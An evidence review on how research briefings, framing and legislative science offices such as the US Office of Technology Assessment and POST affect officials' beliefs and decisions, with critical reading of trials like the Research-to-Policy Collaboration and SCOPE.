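The requirement to justify themselves seems to have reduced bias among the public, although that change could have been due to chance. It clearly increased bias among councillors. In a companion experiment, councillors who had to justify themselves spent 21% longer looking at the information, apparently putting the extra effort into defending a position.

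The increase in bias came from councillors who had been in office for at least five years, while those elected the year before hardly changed. Experienced councillors tended to cite the figures when the figures suited them, and otherwise turned more often to other considerations, such as fairness or staff qualifications. This pattern suggests that politicians learn on the job to argue for a fixed position, but the researchers found it while exploring the data and had not designed the experiment to test it. An adviser who wants a politician to consider unwelcome evidence should probably be wary of asking the politician to defend a position immediately, especially in front of opponents.

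### Why Brazilian officials seemed less biased

Hjort and colleagues found no such bias among Brazilian officials, but few politicians have much at stake in the effects of preschool programmes. Danish parties, by contrast, disagree over public and private provision, and the labels "public" and "private" alone were enough to trigger the bias. It appeared even for road maintenance, which is much less contentious than schooling.

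The tasks also differed. The Brazilians saw a single number from a real study and could move their estimate as far as they liked. The Danes had to work out a percentage from invented figures and then choose the better school, and they could not answer "don't know". Mental calculation leaves more room for motivated reasoning, because people can stop as soon as the answer fits what they already believe. The schools were also imaginary, so the Danes lost nothing by favoring their own side.

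If the arithmetic causes the problem, an adviser can fix most of it by printing "84%" and "77%" in the table. The percentages will help much less if the labels are the cause, because officials will find another reason to reject them. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of councillors the percentages and the other half the raw counts. Until then, it seems prudent to do the arithmetic for officials but not to expect it to settle a dispute between parties.

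A new technical risk may begin more like the Brazilian case and become more like the Danish one. Schiff notes in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, and uses a survey of 129 state legislators to study whether that is changing. The 2021 emails on AI reached both parties about equally, but the same emails might not once each party has a recognised position.

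Opinion on AI can also shift without any briefing. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, compared surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Republican officials moved notably towards majority support for regulation between the surveys. An organisation that briefed Republicans during those months and surveyed them before and after could easily have credited its briefing with the change.

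### Stating a probability in words or numbers

Many advisers who brief officials on a risk prefer to describe its likelihood in words such as "likely", because a percentage can make a guess look scientific. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages to express likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers make officials overconfident in the advice they receive.

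The participants were 407 military officers and civilian officials on two advanced military courses. One group of 208 read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces fighting insurgents. The researchers randomly gave the probabilities either in words or as equivalent percentages, such as "likely" or 65%. Participants then rated their support for the action, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales. The other group of 199 read only one version of the hostage story.

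In the smaller group, percentages made officials less ready to act, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created false confidence. Average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the larger group, numbers made no clear difference to support across the three stories, except in the version of the hostage story also used with the smaller group, where support fell by 0.92 points. One significant result among nine combinations of story and odds would normally be weak evidence, but finding it in both groups makes it more credible. The effect on officials may be specific to that kind of decision, although a larger sample of the general public became more cautious in all three stories.

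One possible explanation is that officials took the words to mean higher probabilities than the researchers did. Suppose an officer would support a rescue only if the intelligence on the hostages' location were at least 70% certain, and takes "likely" to mean about 75%. The officer would support the rescue on hearing "likely" and oppose it on hearing "65%", so giving the number would correct the officer's misunderstanding. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood probability terms better when researchers had chosen them by studying what readers take such words to mean. The standard vocabularies of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and of the American and British intelligence services did worse.

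It is hard to predict from this how officials would respond to a percentage for a technical risk. In the hostage story, caution meant not launching a raid. A cautious official deciding whether to reinforce a dam might spend the money to avoid a flood or wait for another survey. Friedman and colleagues found that numbers made officials more willing to wait for information. If that also holds for dams, a percentage could delay protection as well as encourage it.

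### Two minutes of reading about overconfidence

Officials also have to form their own estimates, and these are often overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 national security officials from more than forty countries to estimate the chance that various statements were true, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they put the chance at 90%, the statement was true only 57% of the time.

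Friedman gave a random subset of officials a short text at the start of the survey. It explained that earlier participants had been badly overconfident, with a graph of their errors, and that nearly everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Their average error score, which is the squared gap between an estimate and the truth, was then 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen the text.

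This is good evidence that a very short briefing can improve officials' judgement, because Friedman scored their answers against known facts. But even the officials who read the text did worse, on average, than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, which requires no knowledge. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from greater caution, which is useful but different from knowing more about the subject. The officials answered immediately after reading, and Friedman did not test whether the effect lasted.

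The same surveys show that the wording of a question can change an official's estimate. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the Islamic State group had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110%, because officials were too ready to believe whichever statement they were shown.

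The same bias could affect a briefing on dams. Suppose officials give a dam a 25% chance of failing when asked about failure, but an 85% chance of holding when asked about that, which implies only a 15% chance of failure. An adviser could then move their estimate up or down by 10 percentage points through the choice of question, without giving any new facts. Friedman advises having people weigh several possible outcomes at once instead of judging one on its own.

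### From opening an email to acting on it

The best-documented effects of framing are on attention. Giving legislators a story or a fact sheet about AI increased clicks and registrations, and an endorsement from an official's own party increased clicks. The evidence that subject lines affect whether officials open an email is weaker, because Purtle and colleagues' trial covered few states. None of these email trials tested whether officials understood what they opened, so they cannot show that framing affects reading in any meaningful sense.

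The evidence on belief comes from questionnaires. The wording of a question changed officials' estimates, and percentages made some officers more cautious about a rescue. The Danish experiments suggest that an official's existing views can matter more than wording or percentages, at least when the evidence carries a political label. The closest measures of action in these studies were requests for a consultation, which economic evidence did not increase, and a stated preference about an imaginary raid. None of the studies shows that better framing has changed a vote, a budget or a regulation.

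## Trials that tracked research use in bills and public statements

Bills and social media posts are a public record of what legislators do after a briefing. Crowley and colleagues searched bills in the US Congress for references to research, and Scott and colleagues searched state legislators' posts about COVID-19. In both trials, legislators whom researchers had contacted used more research language than the control group, but it is much less clear that they decided anything differently.

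### Matching congressional offices with researchers

Crowley and colleagues tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration programme in the 116th Congress, which began in January 2019. They randomly assigned the 96 offices that agreed to take part to either the programme or a control group. The team matched each programme office with researchers who could help with its goals on child and family policy. Before the researchers met with the offices, the team trained them in lobbying rules and how legislative offices work. After the meetings, the researchers might write a fact sheet, testify at a hearing or comment on a draft bill. The control offices received only publicly available research material.

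Coders reviewed 4,372 bills and resolutions from before and after the programme began and identified those on children and families. They then marked each bill that used research, for example by citing scientific evidence, reporting statistics, discussing an experiment or calling for new studies. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2018) reproduces, the coders were not to know which group an office belonged to. In the first six months, the offices introduced 405 child and family bills, of which 108 contained research language.

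The main result is that "23.30% more" of the offices in the programme introduced at least one such bill. This could mean a gap of 23 percentage points or a rate 23% higher than in the control group. Overall, 65.22% of offices introduced one, which matches 60 out of 92, so the analysis seems to have left out four of the 96 offices. If the two groups were equal in size, a gap of 23 points means that about 35 offices in the programme and 25 in the control group introduced a bill, while a rate 23% higher means about 33 and 27.

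A simple test would find the larger gap statistically significant but not the smaller one. Crowley and Scott call the difference significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023), so the larger gap is probably correct. Even so, that gap amounts to about ten offices, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 42 points.

Later accounts make the result sound bigger. Scott (2024), in *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*, writes that legislators in the programme introduced 23% more bills that refer to research, but the trial measured whether an office introduced any such bill, not how many. Offices in the programme were no more likely than the others to introduce a child and family bill, which was never the programme's aim, and were less likely to introduce one without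 research language. The programme therefore seems to have changed the substance, or only the wording, of bills that the offices would have written anyway.

Crowley and colleagues also asked congressional staff, mostly legislative assistants, how much they valued research for different purposes. Staff in the programme valued conceptual use, meaning research that helps them understand an issue, 7% more than the control group did. If the control group's average was 4 on the five-point scale, the difference would be about 0.3 points. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they valued instrumental or tactical use.

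This is weak evidence that staff came to think differently. The p-value for conceptual use was 0.04, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance 4% of the time if the programme had no effect. With three independent comparisons and no effect, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 is about 14%. The staff had also just spent time with helpful researchers and may have wanted to be polite about research. The categories are also less distinct than they sound. For example, Crowley and colleagues count the statement that scientific evidence should be "a basis for making policy decisions" as conceptual, but it sounds more like instrumental use.

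The published statistics are hard to check. The article reports each p-value with an F statistic, which compares the variation a model explains with the variation it does not. In a simple comparison of two groups of this size, the F of 7.03 for conceptual use would give a p-value of about 0.01, but the article reports 0.04. The F of 2.88 for tactical use would give about 0.09, but the article reports 0.36. The mismatch may arise because the models included other variables, so that F describes the whole model and p only the programme's effect. The article does not give the degrees of freedom needed to confirm this, or any margins of error.

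The researchers registered 12 primary outcomes, including research language in public statements, the share of each bill's sections that used research, and the type of use. They planned to measure these for a year before and a year after the programme. The article covers six months on each side, gives only a yes or no for each office, and has no results for public statements. The unreported outcomes may have shown no effect, or the team may not have finished coding them. Either way, the result on bills is one of several that the researchers could have presented as the main finding.

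The 96 offices had already agreed to discuss child and family policy with the team. Their members were similar to Congress as a whole in age, sex and race, but may have been more interested in research. We can't tell from the result how a meeting would affect an office that had turned the team down.

### A year of emails during the pandemic

Scott and colleagues ran SCOPE, a programme that emailed fact sheets to state legislators, from March 2020 to March 2021. It was far larger and cheaper per office. They assigned 3,034 legislators to receive the emails and 1,016 to receive none. The control group was smaller because the team thought it unethical to withhold information from more legislators than the study needed. Some emails covered public health measures such as masks, and others covered social problems that the pandemic might worsen, such as addiction and violence.

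The outcome was the number of original COVID-19 posts on Facebook, Twitter, Medium and YouTube up to June 2021 that contained research language. A computer searched the posts for about 200 phrases, such as "data shows" and "representative sample", which the team had sorted into eight categories.

| Type of language | Average posts, no emails | Average posts, emails | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
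| Any research language | 1.36 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| Research-based concepts | 0.91 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| Data and analysis | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| Creating or sharing new knowledge | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The main finding is that the emails led to 24% more posts with research language (a ratio of 1.24), with a margin of error from 4% to 48%. Scott and colleagues estimate this at 789 extra posts, or about one for every four legislators over 16 months. If every legislator received all 75 emails, the programme sent almost 290 emails for each extra post.

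About 70% of legislators had no such posts, so the researchers used a statistical model that allows for people who would never post about research. The model suits data with so many zeros, but the finding depends on it. The raw averages differ by only 17%, and a simple comparison could not rule out chance. The finding is somewhat more credible because the two groups had posted similar amounts of research language about health in the year before the trial. Spillover to the control group may have hidden part of the effect.

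Nearly all of the raw difference comes from terms for research-based concepts, such as "disparities", "risk factors" and "social determinants". The team chose these terms partly because they appeared in the fact sheets, so legislators who repeated the emails' wording counted as using research, whether they understood the ideas and found them useful or had only picked up a fashionable term. The increase in language about data and analysis is harder to explain as repeated wording, but it is only 7 extra posts for every 100 legislators.

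The emails seem to have reduced legislators' posts about creating or sharing new knowledge, though by how much is unclear. The abstract by Scott and colleagues reports a 31% reduction, but a ratio of 0.31 means 69% fewer posts, and the raw averages differ by 38%. The numbers are small, with roughly 80 posts in the control group and 150 in the much larger group that received emails. Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who already had evidence felt less need to ask for more. That would be a worrying side effect if the emails were about a new risk that scientists poorly understand.

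The trial is fairly good evidence that repeated emails can change the words officials use in public, and it is one of the few randomised trials to involve a technical risk. It does not show that the public got better information, because nobody checked whether the posts were accurate. A legislator who wrote that "data shows" masks are useless against COVID-19 would have counted as using research.

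### Whether research language shows a changed decision

Suppose a member of Congress introduces a bill that says, "Congress finds that peer-reviewed research links home visits by nurses to lower rates of child abuse. The Secretary shall continue to fund such visits on the terms of existing law." The bill would count as research use because it cites research findings. But the same families would get the same visits with the same funding whether or not the bill passed.

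The measure can also miss a decision that research changed. After a briefing on a failed programme, an office might introduce a bill that only replaces "$40 million" with "$10 million". This would count as no research use, even though it is a clear case of instrumental use.

The congressional trial counted calls for new studies as research use, and SCOPE similarly counted language about generating knowledge. But if Scott and colleagues are right that well-informed legislators ask for fewer studies, a successful briefing could lower an office's research-use score.

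Legislators may not write the research language in their bills themselves. Offices in the congressional programme could ask researchers to review a bill or supply wording for it. Crowley, Supplee and colleagues (2023) note in their annotated funding proposal, *Impact and Optimization of the Research-to-Policy Model*, that legislators often borrow text from existing laws and advocacy groups. They therefore planned to give offices a template of model research language and test the improved programme in a second randomised trial. Results for America's *Looking to Make Federal Legislation Evidence-Based?* already offers congressional offices a searchable collection of such provisions. A template could improve policy if it led a department to stop funding programmes that don't work. But the number of bills with research language would rise even if offices copied the template without reading it.

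Crowley and Scott argue, reasonably, that research language in bills matters. They report that federal bills on behavioural health were more than three times as likely to become law if they explicitly cited scientific evidence. Similarly, Penn State researchers who analysed 27,703 state bills on child abuse and neglect report that those that became law were 25–27% more likely to contain research language (Buttikofer, 2026, *Evidence use in child welfare policy tied to legislative success across states*).

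These are correlations, and the length of a bill could explain part of them. Suppose each page of any bill has a 10% chance of containing a phrase such as "data collection". A one-page bill would then have a 10% chance of counting as research use, and a 20-page bill an 88% chance. If longer bills pass more often, perhaps because committee leaders combine popular proposals into one package, bills with research language will pass more often even if that language doesn't help them pass. Experienced staff may also be better at both citing evidence and getting bills passed.

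How common research language appears to be also depends on what researchers count. Crowley and Scott report that the share of bills containing it rose from 59% in 1993 to 70% in 2017, apparently among federal bills on juvenile justice. In the congressional trial, coders found research language in 27% of child and family bills. The two sets of bills cover different subjects, but a broad list of keywords will also pick up routine clauses about collecting data.

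A better test would check whether the evidence supports what each bill proposes. Before the briefings, the researchers could list the programmes with good evidence behind them. Policy experts who did not know which offices had taken part could then judge whether each bill would move money or legal powers towards those programmes. The follow-up of Pakistani civil servants came closer to this because it recorded how much money they recommended for deworming.

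Apollonio and Bero (2009), in *Evidence and argument in policymaking*, compared testimony on workplace smoking in six US states with the laws that resulted. They found that legislatures that heard more discussion of scientific evidence passed stronger restrictions. This is closer to the question that matters, but a comparison of six states cannot show that the testimony was the cause, since legislatures that already favoured strict laws may have invited more scientists.

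Researchers can also follow a decision through the documents that led to it. In *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2021), Yanovitzky and Weber recommend choosing documents that show how policymakers obtained, interpreted and used research, which a final bill seldom does. Their method takes more work than a keyword search, and it fails if officials do not write their reasons down.

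### Evidence on request for English health commissioners

Wilson, Farley and colleagues (2017) had that problem in *Does access to a demand-led evidence briefing service improve uptake and use*. They studied nine clinical commissioning groups, the local bodies that then planned and bought health care for the National Health Service in England. Two groups could request briefings on their own questions from a research centre at the University of York. Three could ask the centre for advice but received only the briefings written for others. The remaining four just received the briefings.

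The service answered 24 questions during the study, on subjects such as loneliness among older people and phone apps for managing illness. Wilson and colleagues classed 16 of the requests as conceptual, five as instrumental and three as symbolic (another name for tactical). The service most clearly influenced decisions on regional policies for treatments of little or no clinical value, where commissioners needed reasons they could defend in public.

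At 12 months, staff with access to the full, tailored service rated their organisation's ability to find and use research at 3.32 out of 5, up from 3.24. Ratings rose from 3.14 to 3.31 among staff who could only ask for advice, and from 3.26 to 3.42 among those who were only sent briefings. There was no sign that the tailored service helped, and staff who had it did not become more likely to say they intended to use research.

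This is weaker evidence against briefings than it may seem. All nine groups received briefings, so the study tested whether it helps to answer an organisation's own questions, not whether briefings work at all. Wilson and colleagues planned to assign the groups at random but did not, partly because one group asked to be a control and others were about to merge. Only 68% of the staff they approached returned the first questionnaire and 44% the second, perhaps because it had 87 questions and took up to 45 minutes. The main outcome was also ambitious, since a briefing on loneliness could improve a decision about loneliness without making the whole organisation better at using research.

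Wilson and colleagues hoped to trace the briefings in minutes and other records but found almost nothing. One to three people usually asked for a briefing and discussed it informally, and the formal meetings mostly approved what others had already worked out. Without written reasons for a decision, a researcher can't tell whether a briefing was ignored or settled the matter in an informal conversation. Congress leaves a much better record, but researchers still can't tell from a bill that cites a study what happened in informal conversations.

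The centre also offered training in how to find and judge research, but nobody took it up. The commissioners seem to have wanted answers more than they wanted to learn how to find them, which may be sensible for busy people. The researchers doubt that mostly conceptual use justifies such an expensive service. A comparison of its cost with the savings from the few decisions on low-value treatments that it informed would be more convincing, but the study did not measure those savings.

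### Reviews of policy briefs

*Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?* (Petkovic, Welch and colleagues, 2018) is itself a systematic review, which collects all the studies on a question by a fixed method. The reviewers searched more than 10,000 records and found six randomised trials. Only two measured use in decisions, and one of those only asked people how likely they were to use a brief. The reviewers conclude that summaries make little or no difference to use. Since several of the trials compared one kind of summary with another, this often means that the format made little difference, not that a summary was no better than none.

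In the trial that measured likely use, American officials received one of four briefs on breast cancer screening. Legislators said they were most likely to use the one with state data and statistics, which they rated 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for state data with personal stories. Legislative staff rated the story version higher, at 3.4, compared with 2.5 for the statistical one. Only 35% of the officials responded, but the result suggests that a brief that suits an aide may not suit the legislator.

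The other trial, which Dobbins led, is more informative because it counted policies. It compared 108 Canadian public health departments working to prevent childhood obesity. One group had access to an online library of research. A second also received seven emails with relevant reviews and short summaries. A third had all of this and a full-time adviser who helped staff find and apply research.

| Change after the programme | Library only | Library and emails | Library, emails and adviser |
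|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated use of evidence in a recent decision | +0.74 | −0.42 | −0.09 |
| Number of evidence-based policies and programmes | −0.28 | +1.67 | −0.19 |

Departments that received the emails adopted more evidence-based policies, although their staff did not report using evidence more. A trial that relied only on staff reports would have missed this gain. The gain is puzzling because the third group, which got the same emails and an adviser, did not improve. The adviser may have distracted staff, or the result may be a fluke. The estimated increase was 1.67, with a margin of error from 0.37 to 2.97, so the true increase could be quite small.

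*Assessing the impact of knowledge communication and dissemination strategies* (Chapman, Pantoja and colleagues, 2021) took a broader view, examining 27 systematic reviews, and found that none provided "sufficient evidence" for any strategy. Getting research to more people did not by itself affect decisions, but there was some support for tailoring messages and for training people to use evidence. Fourteen of the 27 reviews were of critically low quality, and many mixed policymakers with doctors, patients or students, so pooling them does not make up for the shortage of good trials.

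### Replications up to 2026

Researchers have repeated the congressional programme more often than they have repeated the test of its effects. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (2024) lists a pilot and one randomised trial as the earlier evaluations. The pilot matched researchers with ten congressional offices and produced 79 requests for evidence, which shows that the offices wanted evidence but not that it influenced them. A team in Texas adapted the programme for state legislators. *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* (2025) reports that the researchers felt better informed after their training, for instance about what policymakers count as evidence, but this does not show whether the legislators they met made different decisions.

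SCOPE needs repeating too, as Scott and colleagues acknowledge, because legislators may have paid unusual attention to health research during a pandemic. A useful replication would send a third group the same number of emails without research. If those legislators also started posting more about data and risk factors, contact alone would explain the effect.

Many organisations still produce briefs with little evidence about which kinds work. Mohan and White (2025) argue in *Enhancing Policy Impact Through Knowledge Translation* that briefs and other traditional ways of sharing research are not enough to influence policy. In February 2026, Song, Li and colleagues were still arguing for tools to evaluate briefs, in *Components and methodology of evidence briefs for policy*.

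## The Office of Technology Assessment, parliamentary science offices and science fellows

Most of the briefings in these trials came from outside the legislature and stopped when the trial ended. A legislature can instead employ its own experts. Officials can then consult them when a question comes up and get to know them over several years. The best-known example is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995.

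Members of Congress wanted their own experts partly because they distrusted outside ones. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money if Congress approved it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Members also distrusted the White House. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, recounts that the original bill let the president appoint four members of the office's board. Representative Jack Brooks calculated that the president would effectively control seven of the board's eleven votes, and the House gave the seats to members of Congress instead.

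### How a request became a report

Only a committee chair, the board or the office's director could start a study. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Almost every committee asked for at least one report, but a few committees in each chamber made most of the requests.

A team of two to six analysts usually carried out each assessment, with help from contractors, an advisory panel and workshops. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in these panels and workshops, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Outside experts reviewed each draft, and the board had to approve the report before release. Reports typically set out several policy options without choosing between them. During an assessment, the analysts also briefed committee staff, testified at hearings and wrote shorter papers.

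Because they worked for Congress, the analysts had access to information that an outside group would not have. A former head of the energy programme recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that board members could help when a government agency was reluctant to hand over information.

The Congressional Research Service puts the Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 budget at $21.3 million, its highest in cash terms. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) gives $21.97 million, probably because Congress later took back about $0.7 million. The office produced roughly 750 publications, and about 50 a year towards the end. At that rate, the 1995 budget works out to over $400,000 per publication, although it also paid for briefings and testimony.

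A full report from the Office of Technology Assessment took 24 months on average. A Congress also lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by then die. A committee that requested a report on the first day of a Congress could therefore expect to receive it around the last day.

### What congressional staff did with the reports

The Office of Technology Assessment knew that its reports were often hard to use. For *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), five of its staff reviewed 18 reports and interviewed people who had used the office's work in Congress. Eight of the reports had no index, and in some the findings were almost impossible to locate. Most of the current congressional staff they interviewed typically had time to read only the summary, so many offices spent a few minutes on two years of research, much as they would on any other briefing.

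The reviewers also found weaknesses in the advice itself. About eight of the 18 reports proposed policy options with little or no analysis of what they would cost or achieve. Project directors said they most often came up with options by brainstorming with colleagues or just sitting and thinking. The reviewers found problematic lapses of objectivity in seven reports, one of which seemed open to a charge of outright advocacy. The office's own programme managers chose the reports, so the sample may have been better than the office's usual work. Despite these weaknesses, congressional staff of both parties rated the office above similar organisations.

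In a 1985 article, the political scientist David Whiteman distinguished three ways committees used this work. Substantive use helps a committee choose a position when it doesn't have one. Elaborative use helps it work out the details of a position it has broadly taken, and strategic use helps it defend a position it has settled on. Elaborative use has no exact counterpart in the typology of instrumental, conceptual and tactical use, but it may be the most realistic aim for many briefings. For example, a committee that has decided to regulate dams still needs to know which dams to inspect and how often.

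Whiteman (1997), in *Congress and Policy Analysis*, followed 92 congressional "enterprises" (a member or committee and its staff) as they looked for information on four issues in 1985 and 1986. He drew on 318 interviews, two questionnaires and his own observation. He found that congressional staff knew about and used policy analysis more than most earlier studies had suggested, and that the Office of Technology Assessment was an important source on the issues it had studied.

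This is good evidence that the reports reached people, but not that they changed decisions. Patashnik writes that studies of instrumental use in Congress, including an earlier book by Whiteman, have consistently found that policy reports have little independent effect on what legislators do (*Can Congress Do Policy Analysis*, 2019). The two findings are compatible, since a committee can rely heavily on a report to write a bill it would have passed anyway. Patashnik also thinks critics judge Congress by unrealistic standards.

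Carol Weiss interviewed congressional committee staff for *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (1989) and found little sign that research changed how they understood problems, which she had expected to be its main influence on officials. Staff used analysis mostly for political advantage, although they also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. They valued information more when they knew and trusted the source and understood the source's political motives. A permanent office has an advantage because staff have years to learn how far they can trust it.

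### The generic drugs study

The office's first study arose from contradictory testimony that drug manufacturers and administration officials had given a Senate health subcommittee about whether companies could make generic drugs that worked as well as the originals. Edward Kennedy, who chaired both the subcommittee and the office's board, proposed the study. The board had planned to consult an advisory council of outside experts first, but the council was not due to meet for another month. Kunkle reports that Senator Ernest Hollings called the delay "ridiculous", and the board went ahead without the council.

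A panel of medical scientists reported in July 1974, taking much less time than the later average. It concluded that existing standards did not ensure that chemically equivalent drugs would reach the bloodstream in the same way. But most of the methods needed to test for this already existed, and the panel called for an official list of interchangeable drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued testing rules in 1977 and published a list in 1980.

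This is close to the ideal result for an adviser, but it doesn't show that the study caused the rules. Doctors had already reported in 1971 that digoxin, a heart drug, reached very different levels in the blood depending on who made the tablets. By the late 1970s, states were changing their laws to let pharmacists substitute generic drugs, and many asked the FDA to help decide which drugs were interchangeable. The FDA would probably have had to act even without the study, but the study may have made it act sooner or given it a better answer to the manufacturers' objections.

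Supporters have credited the office with much larger effects. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* lists savings of $368 million at the Social Security Administration and $60 billion on synthetic fuels. Congress set up a corporation to subsidise synthetic fuels in 1980, when oil was expensive, and abolished it a few years later, after oil prices had fallen. The Reagan administration had never liked the subsidies. If the corporation already had an 80% chance of being abolished and the office's analysis raised this to 85%, the office could claim 5% of the saving, or $3 billion. That would still be far more than the office cost in its entire existence, but nobody knows how much it contributed, if anything.

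### Neutrality as a way to survive

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bruce Bimber argues that the Office of Technology Assessment stayed neutral because that was the safest thing to do. An expert who advises a president serves one person and gains by supporting that person's policies. The office had to serve both parties, both chambers and competing committees, and could not risk alienating any of them. Bimber therefore disputes the common view that experts inevitably become politicised when they get close to power, arguing that it depends on whom they work for.

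The office's early history fits this account. Its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of subjects to study and lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests and stayed for 14 years. By 1993 many staff wrongly believed that the law prohibited them from making recommendations. Seven of the 18 reports in the internal review contained recommendations anyway, sometimes presented as options.

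Neutrality was harder to maintain when the evidence favoured one side. In 1984 the office published a study that was sceptical of "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The administration accused it of exposing secrets, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit the plan. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. According to Kunkle, the secrecy charges did not hold up, but the office largely avoided contentious issues afterwards.

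An office that avoids controversy can keep the trust of both parties, but it may have little to say about the risks on which they most need advice they can trust. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants officials to understand a technical risk.

### Arguments over the closure

When Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they promised to make government smaller and cheaper. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that closed the Office of Technology Assessment, admitted that it had "done a good job" but said other agencies did the same work. Representative Robert Walker complained that its reports came out after Congress had written the laws they were meant to inform, as Leary (1995) reports in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*. Other critics thought it favoured liberal policies and federal intervention.

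The office had defenders in both parties. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, argued that most other advice to Congress came from people with an agenda. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, pointed out that the other agencies had their own jobs, and that the one that audited federal spending employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. Houghton proposed cutting the office's budget by about a third and moving the office into the Library of Congress. Sternberg reports in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides* that the House narrowly agreed. The Senate appropriations committee objected that the merger would harm the Congressional Research Service, and the final law closed the office instead.

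The complaint that the office was too slow seems the strongest, because the office's own reviewers shared it. But the office could produce good reports quickly when experienced staff already knew the subject, and Congress sometimes passed laws based on its work about five years later. Speeding up the office would have been a more obvious remedy than closing it.

The closure also saved very little, since the office's $22 million was about 1.3% of the $1.7 billion cost of running Congress. In *The Death of an Agency*, Bimber (1998) calls the decision "an exercise in budget symbolism" and argues that Congress chose the office because it was small, obscure and had no constituency to defend it. The office's neutrality contributed to its lack of a constituency. As Gibbons put it, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) suggests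 that the office might have survived if it had taken a side, because one party would then have had a reason to protect it.

The engineer Granger Morgan, who once worked with the office, has emphasised different reasons for its closure at different times. In 1995 he wrote that it was small and "got lost in the dust" of the rush to cut spending. More recently he told the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026) that its very visible work on Star Wars was part of the reason. Both explanations could be true. Congress did not base the closure on any measurement showing that the office had too little influence.

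### What replaced the office

The office's closure allows a comparison between committees that had relied on it and committees that had not. Mclaren's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?* reports that researchers found the committees that had relied on it have not since invited the same level of experts from research organisations to testify. This is one of the few measures of the office's influence that do not depend on opinions of it. But the Republicans took over the committees the year the office closed and may have wanted different witnesses, especially on science and the environment. Having fewer researchers at hearings also does not necessarily lead to worse laws.

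Packard had said that other organisations could take over the work. Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but requests soon fell back to their earlier level. From 2001, Congress also directed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which mainly audits federal spending, to try technology assessment. The first GAO assessment, on identifying people at the border by fingerprints and other physical traits, drew on 35 outside experts. GAO produced only 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team, which planned to grow from 49 analysts to 140.

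That team is still the closest substitute for the OTA in 2026. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* describes extensive internal and external review of its reports. The team also publishes two-page explainers for busy readers. But it has no bipartisan board of legislators overseeing it, as the OTA did, and nobody has shown that its work changes decisions more often.

Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. Campaigners were still calling for its return in April 2026. At a 2006 hearing reported by AIP, however, Representative Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that Congress often lacked political will, not information.

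### Short notes in Westminster

The UK Parliament's equivalent, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), is much smaller than the OTA was. Founded in 1989, it is best known for briefings of about four pages called POSTnotes. Its staff, often with help from doctoral students on three-month placements, interview experts and send drafts out for review. A board of MPs, peers and outside scientists oversees the work. The notes go to any member who wants them, so POST doesn't depend on committee requests as the OTA did.

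A four-page note avoids the OTA's two most obvious problems, because an MP can read it before a debate and POST can write it in months. It also leaves less room for evidence, so readers have to take more on trust. In the main study of research use at Westminster, Kenny, Rose and colleagues (2017) surveyed and interviewed MPs, peers and staff, who wanted research that was credible, relevant, timely and clearly presented. These findings are useful for writing briefings, but they don't show whether MPs who read a POSTnote vote or ask questions differently from those who don't. POST could find out by sending a personal copy to a random half of MPs before a debate and comparing their speeches with those of the other half.

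### What Californian legislators say they lack

For *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* (2023), Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert interviewed 24 people, mostly legislators and staff, about how the state legislature uses health research. One interviewee said that a single committee hearing might cover 25 to 30 bills. Academics answered questions more slowly than lobbyists, so staff in a hurry turned to the lobbyists. A research employee with no scientific background said that lobbyists were "really helpful" because they made the research digestible.

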